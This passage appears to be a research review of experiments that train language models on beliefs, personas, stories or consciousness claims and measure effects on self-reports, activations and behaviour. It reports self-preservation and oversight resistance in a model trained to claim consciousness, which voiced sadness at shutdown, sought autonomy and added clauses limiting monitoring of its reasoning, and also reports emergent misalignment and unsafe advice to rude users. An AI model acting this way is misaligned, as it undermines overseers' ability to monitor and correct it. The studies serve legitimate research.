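The models hadn't simply copied "I don't know" from their training data. The phrase appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies and in 5 of the "worthless" ones, yet training on the "worthless" replies had a smaller effect. Only 3 of the 173 training situations involved knowing something or being tested.

These results are the probabilities the models gave to a printed option, so they don't show how often the models would decline to answer in conversation. They also compare only models trained on opposite reactions, without comparing either to the original model. If training on capable reactions made a model overconfident, the gap would widen even if the model trained on incapable reactions were no more hesitant than the original.

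The researchers had predicted the effect on "I don't know" before running the test. They also correctly predicted that "worthless" models would be less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. The difference was 7 to 15 points. "Incapable" models were 9 to 14 points more likely than "capable" ones to stop working on a maths problem after hearing that their answer was wrong, though in two of the three models worthlessness had almost as large an effect.

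Beck's theory predicted some of the effects on behaviour, but other predictions failed. Belief in being unlovable had no clear effect of its own. In a negotiation task, models with positive beliefs accepted bad deals more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The training didn't change how often models went along with a user's wrong answer. Models' confidence and their tendency to give up on hard problems depended mostly on the tone of the training, whichever belief it expressed.

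Some effects also depended heavily on the model. When a user objected to its answer, Llama-3.1-8B was 11 to 47 points more likely to change it after negative training than after positive training. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the difference was never more than about one point.

These changes don't resemble emergent misalignment. Each belief adapter for Llama-3.1-8B gave at most one misaligned answer in 800, compared with 71 to 139 for adapters trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The belief adapters also still refused harmful requests. A test for misalignment alone would not have detected that the models had become less willing to give correct answers.

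Training on a neutral style with no emotional content also made some models less likely to suggest seeking help when users described being in distress. Compared with the original models, the rate fell by 33 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 points in Qwen3-8B. It fell by 10 points in Gemma-4-E4B, which could have been chance. Wu and colleagues attribute this side effect to training a model to speak as a person. The training replies were also brief, and shorter answers may have left less room for such advice, as happened with investment warnings in Han's Korean experiment.

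### Adding the belief without training

If a single change inside the model causes the shifts at every level, adding that change to an untrained model should reproduce them. Wu and colleagues recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, while trained and untrained models read the 12 questions about immediate thoughts. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction for each belief. They added each direction to the untrained model's activations one layer at a time, trying three layers and three strengths.

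This moved answers at the other levels towards the right belief in 7 of 9 settings in Llama-3.1-8B and in 5 of 9 in each of two other models. The largest shifts were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points, or 30–60% of the shift from training. So a direction measured on one kind of question reproduces part of the effect on the others. But since the direction comes from a trained model, it could also include the general preference for certain sentences that appeared in the "Say something" check.

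Telling a model what character to play can produce similar conduct to training it on that character's reactions. When the researchers stated the belief in the prompt instead of training the model, they reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B's "I don't know" answers and its tendency to stop after being told it was wrong.

### Models trained to say they are conscious

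The belief replies almost never named the belief. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues instead trained models on short question-and-answer examples in which the model explicitly claimed consciousness and feelings while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention, such as whether the model minded being shut down, wanted a lasting memory or objected to people monitoring its reasoning.

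Before training, GPT-4.1 denied being conscious and expressed no sadness about being shut down. Afterwards it sometimes expressed sadness, and it also asked for more autonomy and said AI systems deserve moral consideration. Its views on having a body, or on researchers testing it with hostile prompts, didn't clearly change. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less.

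The training also changed GPT-4.1's actions slightly. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It did so openly and only when asked for its own contribution, and Chua and colleagues didn't observe it sabotaging any task. A reader noted that DeepSeek-V3.1, the only other trained model with results on these tests of behavior, showed almost no effect on most questions about safety research.

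The content of the claim seems to matter. Chua and colleagues trained a control version of GPT-4.1 to say it was running on a toaster, a similarly odd claim about itself, and it behaved much like the original. They trained two other controls, one to deny being conscious and one to claim to be a conscious human. The "human" model behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI, so the preferences don't come only from imitating people.

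Another reader objected that the preferences weren't new. They asked the original GPT-4.1 whether various things would be good or bad for a conscious AI, and it rated deletion of the AI's weights −4, monitoring of its reasoning −2 and greater autonomy +4. Across the 20 questions, these ratings correlated with the trained model's preferences at r = 0.77. On this view, GPT-4.1 already made these judgments about conscious AIs, and training only taught it to say it was conscious, which led it to apply them to itself.

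The reader acknowledged that this was a single answer to a single prompt, but the objection is convincing. It explains why the toaster claim had so little effect, since not much follows from running on a toaster. It also explains why telling GPT-4.1 in a system prompt to act as if it were conscious had even stronger effects than training. One of the researchers agreed that most of the preferences were what one would expect, but replied that models differ. For example, Claude Opus 4.0, which expressed similar preferences without any such training, talked less about autonomy than the trained GPT-4.1 did.

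The researcher also trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself while playing a conscious AI, to test whether the wider changes had occurred because the original training answers sounded unlike anything it would normally write. The effect became stronger, perhaps because the new answers were longer and said more about consciousness. This makes the unfamiliar style an unlikely cause and adds to the evidence that the content was responsible.

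### Rewarding expressions of feeling

Ishikawa and colleagues wrote 100 questions about topics such as death, change and independence. They used 90 of them to train five small models, rewarding the models for answering as if they had feelings and a will of their own. The original model judged the answers. After training, Qwen3-4B said that it felt anxious about the end of its existence, while the version trained with the reward reversed said that, as an AI, it couldn't feel anxious.

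The two versions differed much less on ordinary tests. The expressive models scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower on TruthfulQA. They were also 0.4 to 3.6 points less accurate when a question didn't give enough information to tell which of two people it was about, apparently because they guessed.

The expressive models scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher on a sycophancy test in which users often suggested an answer or doubted the right one. Ishikawa and colleagues interpret this as resistance to misleading users. But their scoring program counted only answers it could find word for word, and the expressive models stated an answer in that form more often. In all five models, that increase was larger than the increase in correct answers, so the expressive models may simply have been more direct.

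These models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and the main comparison was only with the reversed version. The results suggest that training a model to talk about feelings needn't do much damage to its abilities. They can't show whether a model that says it fears death would act differently when someone tries to switch it off.

### Own replies and other people's thoughts

According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people learn about themselves by observing what they do. If they watch someone else panic over a late bus, they should learn about that person rather than themselves. If something similar happens in a language model, the effect of training on a reaction should depend on whether the reaction is presented as the model's own.

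Wu and colleagues tested this by presenting the same sentences in four ways: as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as notes in a thought record that the model keeps, and as sample answers on a therapy worksheet. The table shows the average shift towards the trained belief at the untrained levels.

| Model | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Own thought record | Worksheet |
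|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

All three models shifted most when trained on their own replies, and the difference from training on Sam's thoughts is unlikely to be due to chance. But training on Sam's thoughts still produced a shift 75–82% as large. The thought record is an even bigger problem for the comparison with self-perception, because it was written in the first person and was the model's own, yet it had less effect than a stranger's thoughts.

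The format of the data may explain some of these differences. The "own replies" data had the same format as the questionnaire, which describes a situation, asks a question and scores a first-person reply. The thought record and the worksheet were less like the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their four versions differed in format as well as in whose reactions they contained. They conclude that it matters whether a model produces the reactions as its own replies, not whether the text uses "I".

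The models distinguished, to a small extent, whose thoughts they had learned. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire to ask about Sam, models trained on Sam's thoughts shifted more for Sam than for themselves, while models trained on their own replies shifted more for themselves. But the models' judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by nearly as much. The models had mostly learned how people in general react, and they applied this to themselves too.

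By contrast, in the experiment on insecure code in base models, labelling the writer "User_2" instead of "Assistant" prevented most of the misalignment. The two experiments used different models and measures, but their training data could plausibly explain the difference. The label "User_2" sets the writer apart from the assistant, while Sam was the only person in his training data, so nothing there suggested that other people would react differently.

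### Traits from characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* goes further by using training stories that are about human characters and never mention the assistant. Before training, Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after training on stories in which a character's body language suggested they liked spreadsheets, and fell to 16% after stories in which it suggested they disliked them. After neutral stories, it was 43%. The liking also spread to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

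The results for GPT-4.1 were less clear. It chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before training, 67% after training on the "liking" stories, and 19% after training on the "disliking" ones. Only the effect of the "liking" stories is well supported, because the starting rate was already low and neutral stories also made the model choose spreadsheets much less often.

A stricter test also weakens the finding that training GPT-4.1 on 100 stories about a spiteful helper was enough to make it give harmful advice to rude users. In some of those conversations, the model may have dropped good advice to placate an angry user, so the researchers wrote fixed conversations in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. The same model made almost no unsafe recommendations in these conversations. A model trained on 2,000 such stories recommended the unsafe option to rude users in 8–64% of cases,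 depending on the question, and almost never to polite ones. So a model can take on this trait from stories, but it may need many more examples than the earlier result suggested.

The researchers also tested which characters influence the assistant most. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories about helpful and dismissive characters, each kind with its own quirk. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows, or the other way round. The assistant later copied the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, it mostly copied the dismissive characters instead.

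In another version, the stories were identical except for the university named on objects such as the character's cup. GPT-4.1 copied characters linked to elite universities such as MIT 49.6% of the time, and those linked to less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time, even though the chats had nothing to do with universities. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans. A character's similarity to the assistant in behavior and status therefore seems to matter more than whether the character is an AI.

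As an alternative to the persona selection model, *Story Imprinting* proposes that training on stories links a response to the language model's internal state at the point where the response appears, and that a similar state in an ordinary chat then triggers the same response. A polite, knowledgeable helper would produce a similar state whether that helper is a person in a story or the assistant in a chat.

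*Slot Machines* (2026) gives some evidence that models don't store information about themselves separately from information about others. In the models tested, traits that an assistant or user claimed in a conversation had mostly the same internal representation as traits of a third person. The experiment used text in a prompt, so it doesn't show how training changes the way a model represents itself.

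### How much depends on speaking as oneself

In the three models that Wu and colleagues tested, the shift was about a fifth to a quarter smaller when the reactions were attributed to Sam, and part of that difference may be due to format. Most of the effect came from what the sentences expressed. The toaster control and the stories also support this conclusion, though *Story Imprinting* has no condition in which the assistant displays the same traits in its own voice, so it's unknown how much stronger the effect would be in that case. Developers therefore can't make harmful reactions safe by attributing them to somebody else.

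But training rewarded the model for writing the reactions even when they belonged to Sam. It also rewarded the model for writing the stories in the main experiments, which the assistant wrote in reply to a user's request. A better test of self-perception would put the same sentences in the user's messages, where the model would read them without learning to produce them, and compare the result with that of training on the model's own replies.

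## Whether a model's self-description matches its conduct

Many researchers measure dispositions with questionnaires because asking a model about itself is quick and easy. Wu and colleagues' questionnaire partly measured a habit of speech, and other self-ratings may have the same problem. Researchers can check for this by comparing a model's self-ratings with what it does.

### Personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks

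Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models two questionnaires that psychologists use with people, one on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. After post-training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than before. Most of their scores also varied less from run to run, and their traits correlated much as they do in people, with higher self-regulation accompanying lower neuroticism.

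The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology, which produced five measures of behaviour.

| Measure | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn rewards and bad ones bring penalties |
| Stereotyping | Matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" |
| Knowing what it knows | Answered factual questions, some about invented things, and said how confident it was |
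| Consistent confidence | Reviewed each answer and rated its confidence again |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after a user gave the opposite view |

The expected results came from research on people, which has found, for example, that people with more self-regulation take fewer risks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% by chance. The larger models did somewhat better. Their links went in the same direction as in people 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the second figure was clearly above chance. Today's best models are much more capable than any of these, so they may describe themselves more accurately.

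The percentages for individual models come from comparing each model with itself across different prompts, sampling settings and repeated runs, to see whether it behaves more sycophantically when it rates itself as more agreeable. This is a demanding test because post-trained models give similar ratings every time, so a model could describe itself accurately in every run and still show no correlation. The results are strong evidence that we can't interpret a model's questionnaire answers as we would a person's, but weaker evidence that the answers contain no information.

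### Personas assigned by a prompt

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, or to have good self-regulation, using three styles of prompt. They then tested how well a model's answers predicted whether it had received the persona. With one style of prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the agreeable persona by about 50 (e^3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (e^0.03).

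Across the three styles of prompt, the agreeable persona had a small and inconsistent effect on sycophancy, and the self-regulation persona had no significant effect on risk-taking. According to the plain-language summary of *The Personality Illusion* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, such prompts have a "much weaker effect" on a model's conduct than on its self-description.

These personas were instructions in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a persona into the weights. Prompted personas do sometimes change behaviour. Wu and colleagues reproduced most of the behavioural effects of training on a belief by stating the belief in the prompt. One possible reason the results differ is that their tasks were more closely related to the beliefs. A model playing someone incapable has a clear reason to choose "I don't know", but it is less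 clear why an agreeable character would change its mind about a moral dilemma.

### Training on essays by people with known personalities

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5, on 2,467 personal essays by writers labelled high or low on each Big Five trait. The trained models each wrote an essay and then completed a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers used three versions of the questionnaire, with numbers, phrases or letters as the possible answers, because earlier studies had found that such changes could greatly alter a model's scores.

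Fine-tuning reduced the variation in answers by about 15–33%, which makes the questionnaire look more reliable. But the models rarely reproduced a whole personality profile. Five traits, each high or low, give 32 possible profiles, and guessing would match one on average. No fine-tuned model matched more than three, although the prompt told it which profile to imitate. Gemma-7B matched three before fine-tuning and only one or two afterwards.

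Matching a whole profile is a strict standard. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), or in two or three of the 32 cases. The low scores are therefore compatible with modest success on single traits. Rajput and colleagues argue, also fairly, that reporting only single traits exaggerates success.

Steadier scores don't show that a model has acquired a personality, because a model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to everything would also have perfectly steady scores. Rajput and colleagues didn't test behaviour, and they suspect that free-form essays contain too few clues to personality. They recommend training on people's responses to particular situations. Wu and colleagues did something close to this, with far fewer words and more success.

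### Letting the model choose a trait

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including sarcastic, remorseful, loving and malicious personas. For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model wrote replies in character, and the researchers used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer those replies to its own ordinary ones. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both.

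After that last step, asking the model about its character would mostly show how well it had learned its own reflections, so Maiya and colleagues measured what they call revealed preferences instead. A system prompt named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and an LLM judge decided which of the two traits the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 answers to give each trait an Elo score, a chess rating that here rises when the judge picks that trait over another.

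Training on the loving persona made gentle traits win more often and arrogant ones less often. It also made the three models' rankings of the traits more alike, raising the average correlation between them from 0.44 to 0.87.

The researchers compared training with two other ways of creating a persona: a system prompt, and steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations as it runs. They told each model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self, then used a classifier to predict the persona from the reply. Models with prompted personas often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steered personas lasted much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and trained personas lasted best on average. An LLM judge rated the trained models' replies more coherent than the steered models' in 78–94% of comparisons. It rated them more coherent than the prompted models' replies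 about 90% of the time in Llama and Qwen, but only 57% of the time in Gemma.

This is good evidence that a trained style can become a model's default, but the choices measured are mostly stylistic. "Pedantic" and "supportive" describe ways of talking, and the classifier tested for a recognisable voice. Maiya and colleagues say their training changes "manner over content". When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic models all declined to help, each in its own voice.

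Maiya and colleagues also tested the models' abilities, which gives a little more evidence about conduct. They report notable losses only for the malicious persona, whose instructions called for misleading advice. But Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona, which resembles the warm models, and to 47.9% with a persona that tells users hard truths. Since two such different personas led to almost the same loss, the fine-tuning is a more likely cause than the tone. In the other two models, these personas changed the score by about 3 points or less. The tests were multiple-choice, though, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made their extra mistakes in free-text answers.

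### Models that can describe their training

Some models seem able to report how training has changed them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could describe tendencies they had learned from examples. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of that paper's questions, which ask a model to rate from 0 to 100 how secure its code is and how well aligned it is with human values. A model trained on insecure code could report its misalignment in its answers. This is more impressive than a sensible score on a personality test, because the training replies contained code and no statements about the model.

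*Looking Inward* (2024) reports more exact self-knowledge in models trained to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But models that fill in personality questionnaires usually haven't had training in self-prediction.

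### Twenty answers to the same question

A rating from 0 to 100 gives a model little room to contradict itself. Graham and colleagues asked 175 open questions 20 times each, choosing short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously good answer. One asked whether it was fine to drive home after four beers. A judge model sorted each set of 20 answers into groups, separating answers that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The researchers then calculated the entropy

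H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. If all 20 answers agree, the number is 1. If they split evenly between two positions it is 2, and if one answer differs from the other 19 it is about 1.2.

Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, while GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When Graham and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. The fine-tuned model also gave conflicting answers about how it differed from a standard assistant. In one it said, fairly accurately, that it could generate malware, and in another that it specialised in romantic stories, though most of its answers were vaguer.

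The model trained on facts that fitted Adolf Hitler was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" The persona selection model's distribution over possible characters can explain why a language model presents itself differently in different conversations, but not why it would identify the user as Hitler.

Damage from fine-tuning may explain some of the contradictions. The insecure-code model's score on school maths problems fell from 94% to 78%. But the Hitler model was as good at maths as before, and it still contradicted itself more than the original model did.

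Contradictory self-descriptions may also be accurate in a sense. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 misbehaved only some of the time after training on insecure code. If a model calls itself dangerous in one conversation and harmless in the next, its answers might be a fair guide to such mixed behaviour when many are taken together, though a single answer would reveal very little.

Graham and colleagues also tested whether the tone of the training data affected the models' consistency. They had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left-wing or right-wing answers to technical economics questions, written in dry academic prose. For a second version, a language model rewrote the answers in the casual tone of an AI assistant while keeping their content. On the 175 questions, the change of tone made no discernible difference to how often the models contradicted themselves. Mixing an equal number of ordinary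 examples into the training data restored the original model's consistency.

A smaller test by the same team gave a different result. It used 20 factual questions, each framed in three ways, such as by a user who hopes the answer is yes or by one who hopes it is no. The models trained on the casual answers were as consistent as the chat models, while those trained on the dry answers were less consistent. There were only a few training runs, so neither result is strong evidence about tone. A model that contradicts itself less often also doesn't necessarily behave better, since it can be consistently biased.

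### When writing an essay changes an opinion

A model's stated opinions can also change within a conversation. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (PNAS, 2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues adapted experiments in which people argue against their own views. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four questions, giving its true perceptions.

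In the second of two experiments, the researchers ran 900 conversations with GPT-4o. In half of them, they told it that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had plenty of one kind and the other would be more useful. In the rest, they told it which essay to write. The table shows GPT-4o's average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Told what to write | Offered a choice |
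|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between GPT-4o's ratings after the two Putin essays was about a third larger when it had a nominal choice of which to write. Lehr and colleagues argue that the choice would make no difference if the essay's tone were simply carrying over into the ratings. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another language model, didn't explain the effect either. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they don't claim it is conscious.

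They also describe the effects as far larger than those in people, with values of d up to 4.18. This comparison is misleading because d depends on how much the scores vary. Scores in a human experiment vary because people have different opinions, but here one model answered the same questions repeatedly, so its scores varied little and even a moderate change produced a huge d. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) more usefully reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership about 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one.

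Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment but added conversations in which the user supplied the essay instead of asking the model to write it. The ratings still shifted towards the essay's view, even though GPT-4o hadn't written it. This is a serious problem for a comparison with dissonance or self-perception, which both depend on people regarding the behaviour as their own.

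But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on choice, which was Lehr and colleagues' main evidence. They argue that small changes in wording often affect models unexpectedly, and the offer of a choice was also a change in wording. That is plausible, but testing it would require several differently worded offers and orders. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data contradicted the criticism.

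Vaidis and colleagues found almost no effect of choice in their replication with students, which makes the effect in GPT-4o harder to interpret. GPT-4o may resemble the people described in psychology textbooks more than it resembles those students. Its training data probably included many accounts of the classic result, and it could have learned the pattern from them.

Other models don't necessarily behave like GPT-4o. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) simulated three classic experiments with characters played by Gemma 2, including a version of Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. When the model simply played the characters, their attitudes didn't change in any of the experiments. They did change when the researchers made the model reason through the steps of a particular theory, such as looking for conflicts between a character's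 beliefs and actions, or inferring the character's attitude from what it had done.

The simulations reproduced the classic results whether the steps came from Festinger's theory, Bem's or a third one, so they can't show which theory is right. The researchers had also adjusted the scenes by hand until the results were stable. They treat this as part of the method, and it did reveal details the original theories had left vague, but it makes the final match with human results weak evidence about how models behave without such adjustments.

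### How writing in a conversation differs from training

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in a model's stated belief as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where y is the answer to a question x, c is the text that has built up in the conversation, and ∅ means no such text. The paper defines a shift in behaviour the same way, with an action, such as using a software tool, in place of the answer.

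Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights, so its answer to the same prompt can change without any earlier conversation. If GPT-4o becomes kinder to Putin after writing an essay, the effect disappears when the user starts a new chat, whereas a model trained to be sarcastic will be sarcastic from its first reply. Even if every criticism of the essay experiments is wrong, they therefore can't show that training on a style changes attitudes.

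In long conversations, both processes can operate at once. An assistant trained to sound warm writes warm replies, which then influence what it writes next. Maiya and colleagues ran a test in which context and training conflicted. The original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The researchers then measured how well a classifier could still recognise the persona, with 1 as a perfect score. Models trained only with DPO scored 0.66 to 0.84, because they often copied the ordinary voice of the first reply. Models also trained on their own reflections and conversations scored 0.86 to 0.95.

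## What changes inside the model

Questionnaires record how a model describes itself, and behavioural tests record what it does in the situations a researcher thought to try. A model's activations as it processes text provide a third kind of evidence. If training on calm replies changed only the model's choice of words, its activations should stay much the same until shortly before it picks each word. If the training also changed a disposition, the activations might differ much earlier in the computation.

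### How researchers find an activation direction

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and after each layer the token's activation is a list of thousands of numbers. An activation direction is a pattern in these numbers that tracks a concept, such as anger. The usual way to find one is to record activations h on text that has the trait and on text that doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

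v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found directions for 171 emotions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion. To get an emotion's direction, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token of each, when the emotion should be clear, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main activation patterns found in emotionally neutral text.

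A direction found this way might track emotional words instead of the concept. To check, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol. Activity along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became dangerous.

Researchers can read a direction in a model's activations, add it or remove it. Reading it means measuring how far an activation points in that direction. This can show that the model distinguishes calm situations from desperate ones, but not that the distinction affects what it does. Adding the direction, known as steering, shows whether it can change behaviour, but adding a large amount may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that steered answers are sometimes incoherent, and that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument".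 Removing the direction tests whether the model's normal behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may have another way of producing it.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and a model's average activation was (4, 5, 1) on frustrated text and (1, 1, 1) on neutral text. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the frustration direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). We project an activation onto v by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The table shows invented activations for the same prompt.

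| Model | Activation | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 3, 1) | 3.6 |
| Trained on calm replies | (1, 1, 4) | 1.4 |
| Trained on ordinary replies | (1.5, 1.5, 3) | 2.1 |

For the original model, the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.6. Training on calm replies lowers it by 2.2, but training on ordinary replies lowers it by 1.5, so the calm tone accounts for only 0.7 of the 2.2. The projection also does not reflect the largest change, in the third number, because v has a zero there.

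To steer the original model towards frustration with a strength of 2, a researcher would add 2v, giving (3.2, 4.6, 1) and a projection of 5.6. To remove the frustration direction, the researcher would subtract 3.6v, giving (−0.16, 0.12, 1) and a projection of zero.

Experiments on real models also need a tone-neutral control, because a shift along a "warmth" direction is hard to interpret without one. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits shifted the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base. One direction, shared by all 24 models, made up about half of each shift. Traits that were opposites in behaviour didn't produce opposite shifts, even after the researchers removed the shared direction. Because the starting model had only been pre-trained, the shared part may mostly reflect learning to answer questions, and it could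 be smaller in a model that is already an assistant.

### Training Gemma to stay calm

Google's Gemma models sometimes react to repeated criticism with what looks like despair. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles, then told them several times that their answers were wrong. One reply from Gemma-3-27B included "IM BREAKING DOWN" and a long row of sad faces. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma-3-27B scored 5 or more over 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

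Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details of Gemma's post-training, so they couldn't say whether training on a style was responsible.

They then tried to remove the distress through training. To collect calm replies, they added reassurance to the prompts, kept the replies that scored 0 or 1, and then deleted the reassurance. For SFT, they used 650 calm replies mixed with 500 ordinary examples. For DPO, they used 280 pairs, each with a calm reply and a more frustrated reply to the same puzzle.

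SFT didn't reduce the distress, even on puzzles like those in the training data. A second SFT dataset, written in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, made it slightly worse. DPO cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. It also worked on factual and opinion questions, although all the training pairs were about number puzzles. The model's scores on tests of maths, science, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall.

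Soligo and colleagues suspect that SFT failed partly because it made the model wordier, which left more room for emotional remarks. On one set of puzzles, the model's average reply grew from 447 words to 836 after the first kind of SFT and 1,074 after the second. After DPO, the average was 433.

The training examples suggest another reason. One "calm" reply, with a score of 0, still contained the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". SFT would teach the model to copy that sentence, whereas DPO mainly teaches it how the calm reply differs from the more frustrated one. The two methods also differed in learning rate and amount of data, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can train a model on the intended style and fail to get it.

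DPO made Gemma less likely to start expressing distress, but didn't teach it to recover. When the researchers had the model continue replies that were already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. That was lower than the rate for the original Gemma and about the same as for the version with only pre-training.

### Did training change more than Gemma's wording?

Soligo and colleagues worried that DPO might have taught Gemma to stop expressing distress without removing whatever had produced the distress. They reasoned that if only the wording had changed, training the last layers should be enough, since these are closest to the choice of words. But training only the last 20 layers did little to reduce expressions of distress, while training layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as training all of them.

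They also measured emotion in the middle layers. They sorted 1,200 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary into six basic emotions, such as anger, sadness and joy, and calculated how strongly each layer's activations favoured those tokens, compared with ordinary conversations. In the original Gemma, the scores for negative emotions were already high 20 to 40 tokens before the model first expressed any emotion.

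The researchers then had both versions process the same frustrated conversations, so differences in the text couldn't explain differences in the scores. Negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the DPO model. Soligo and colleagues conclude that in Gemma, DPO reduced internal negative emotion as well as its expression.

This is good evidence that the change went deeper than the final choice of words. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because the score measures how ready the model is to produce emotional words, and DPO had trained it not to produce them. The score could have missed a state that affected Gemma's actions without favouring words like "sad". The researchers acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when a measurement can only be checked against the emotion in the text. They also didn't steer Gemma with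 these scores to see whether the internal change affected how it acted.

### Which layers the training changes

The importance of Gemma's middle layers might also have a more general explanation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject and tested them on others. The rates of unsafe advice roughly followed a line:

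Φ⁻¹(rate on other subjects) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

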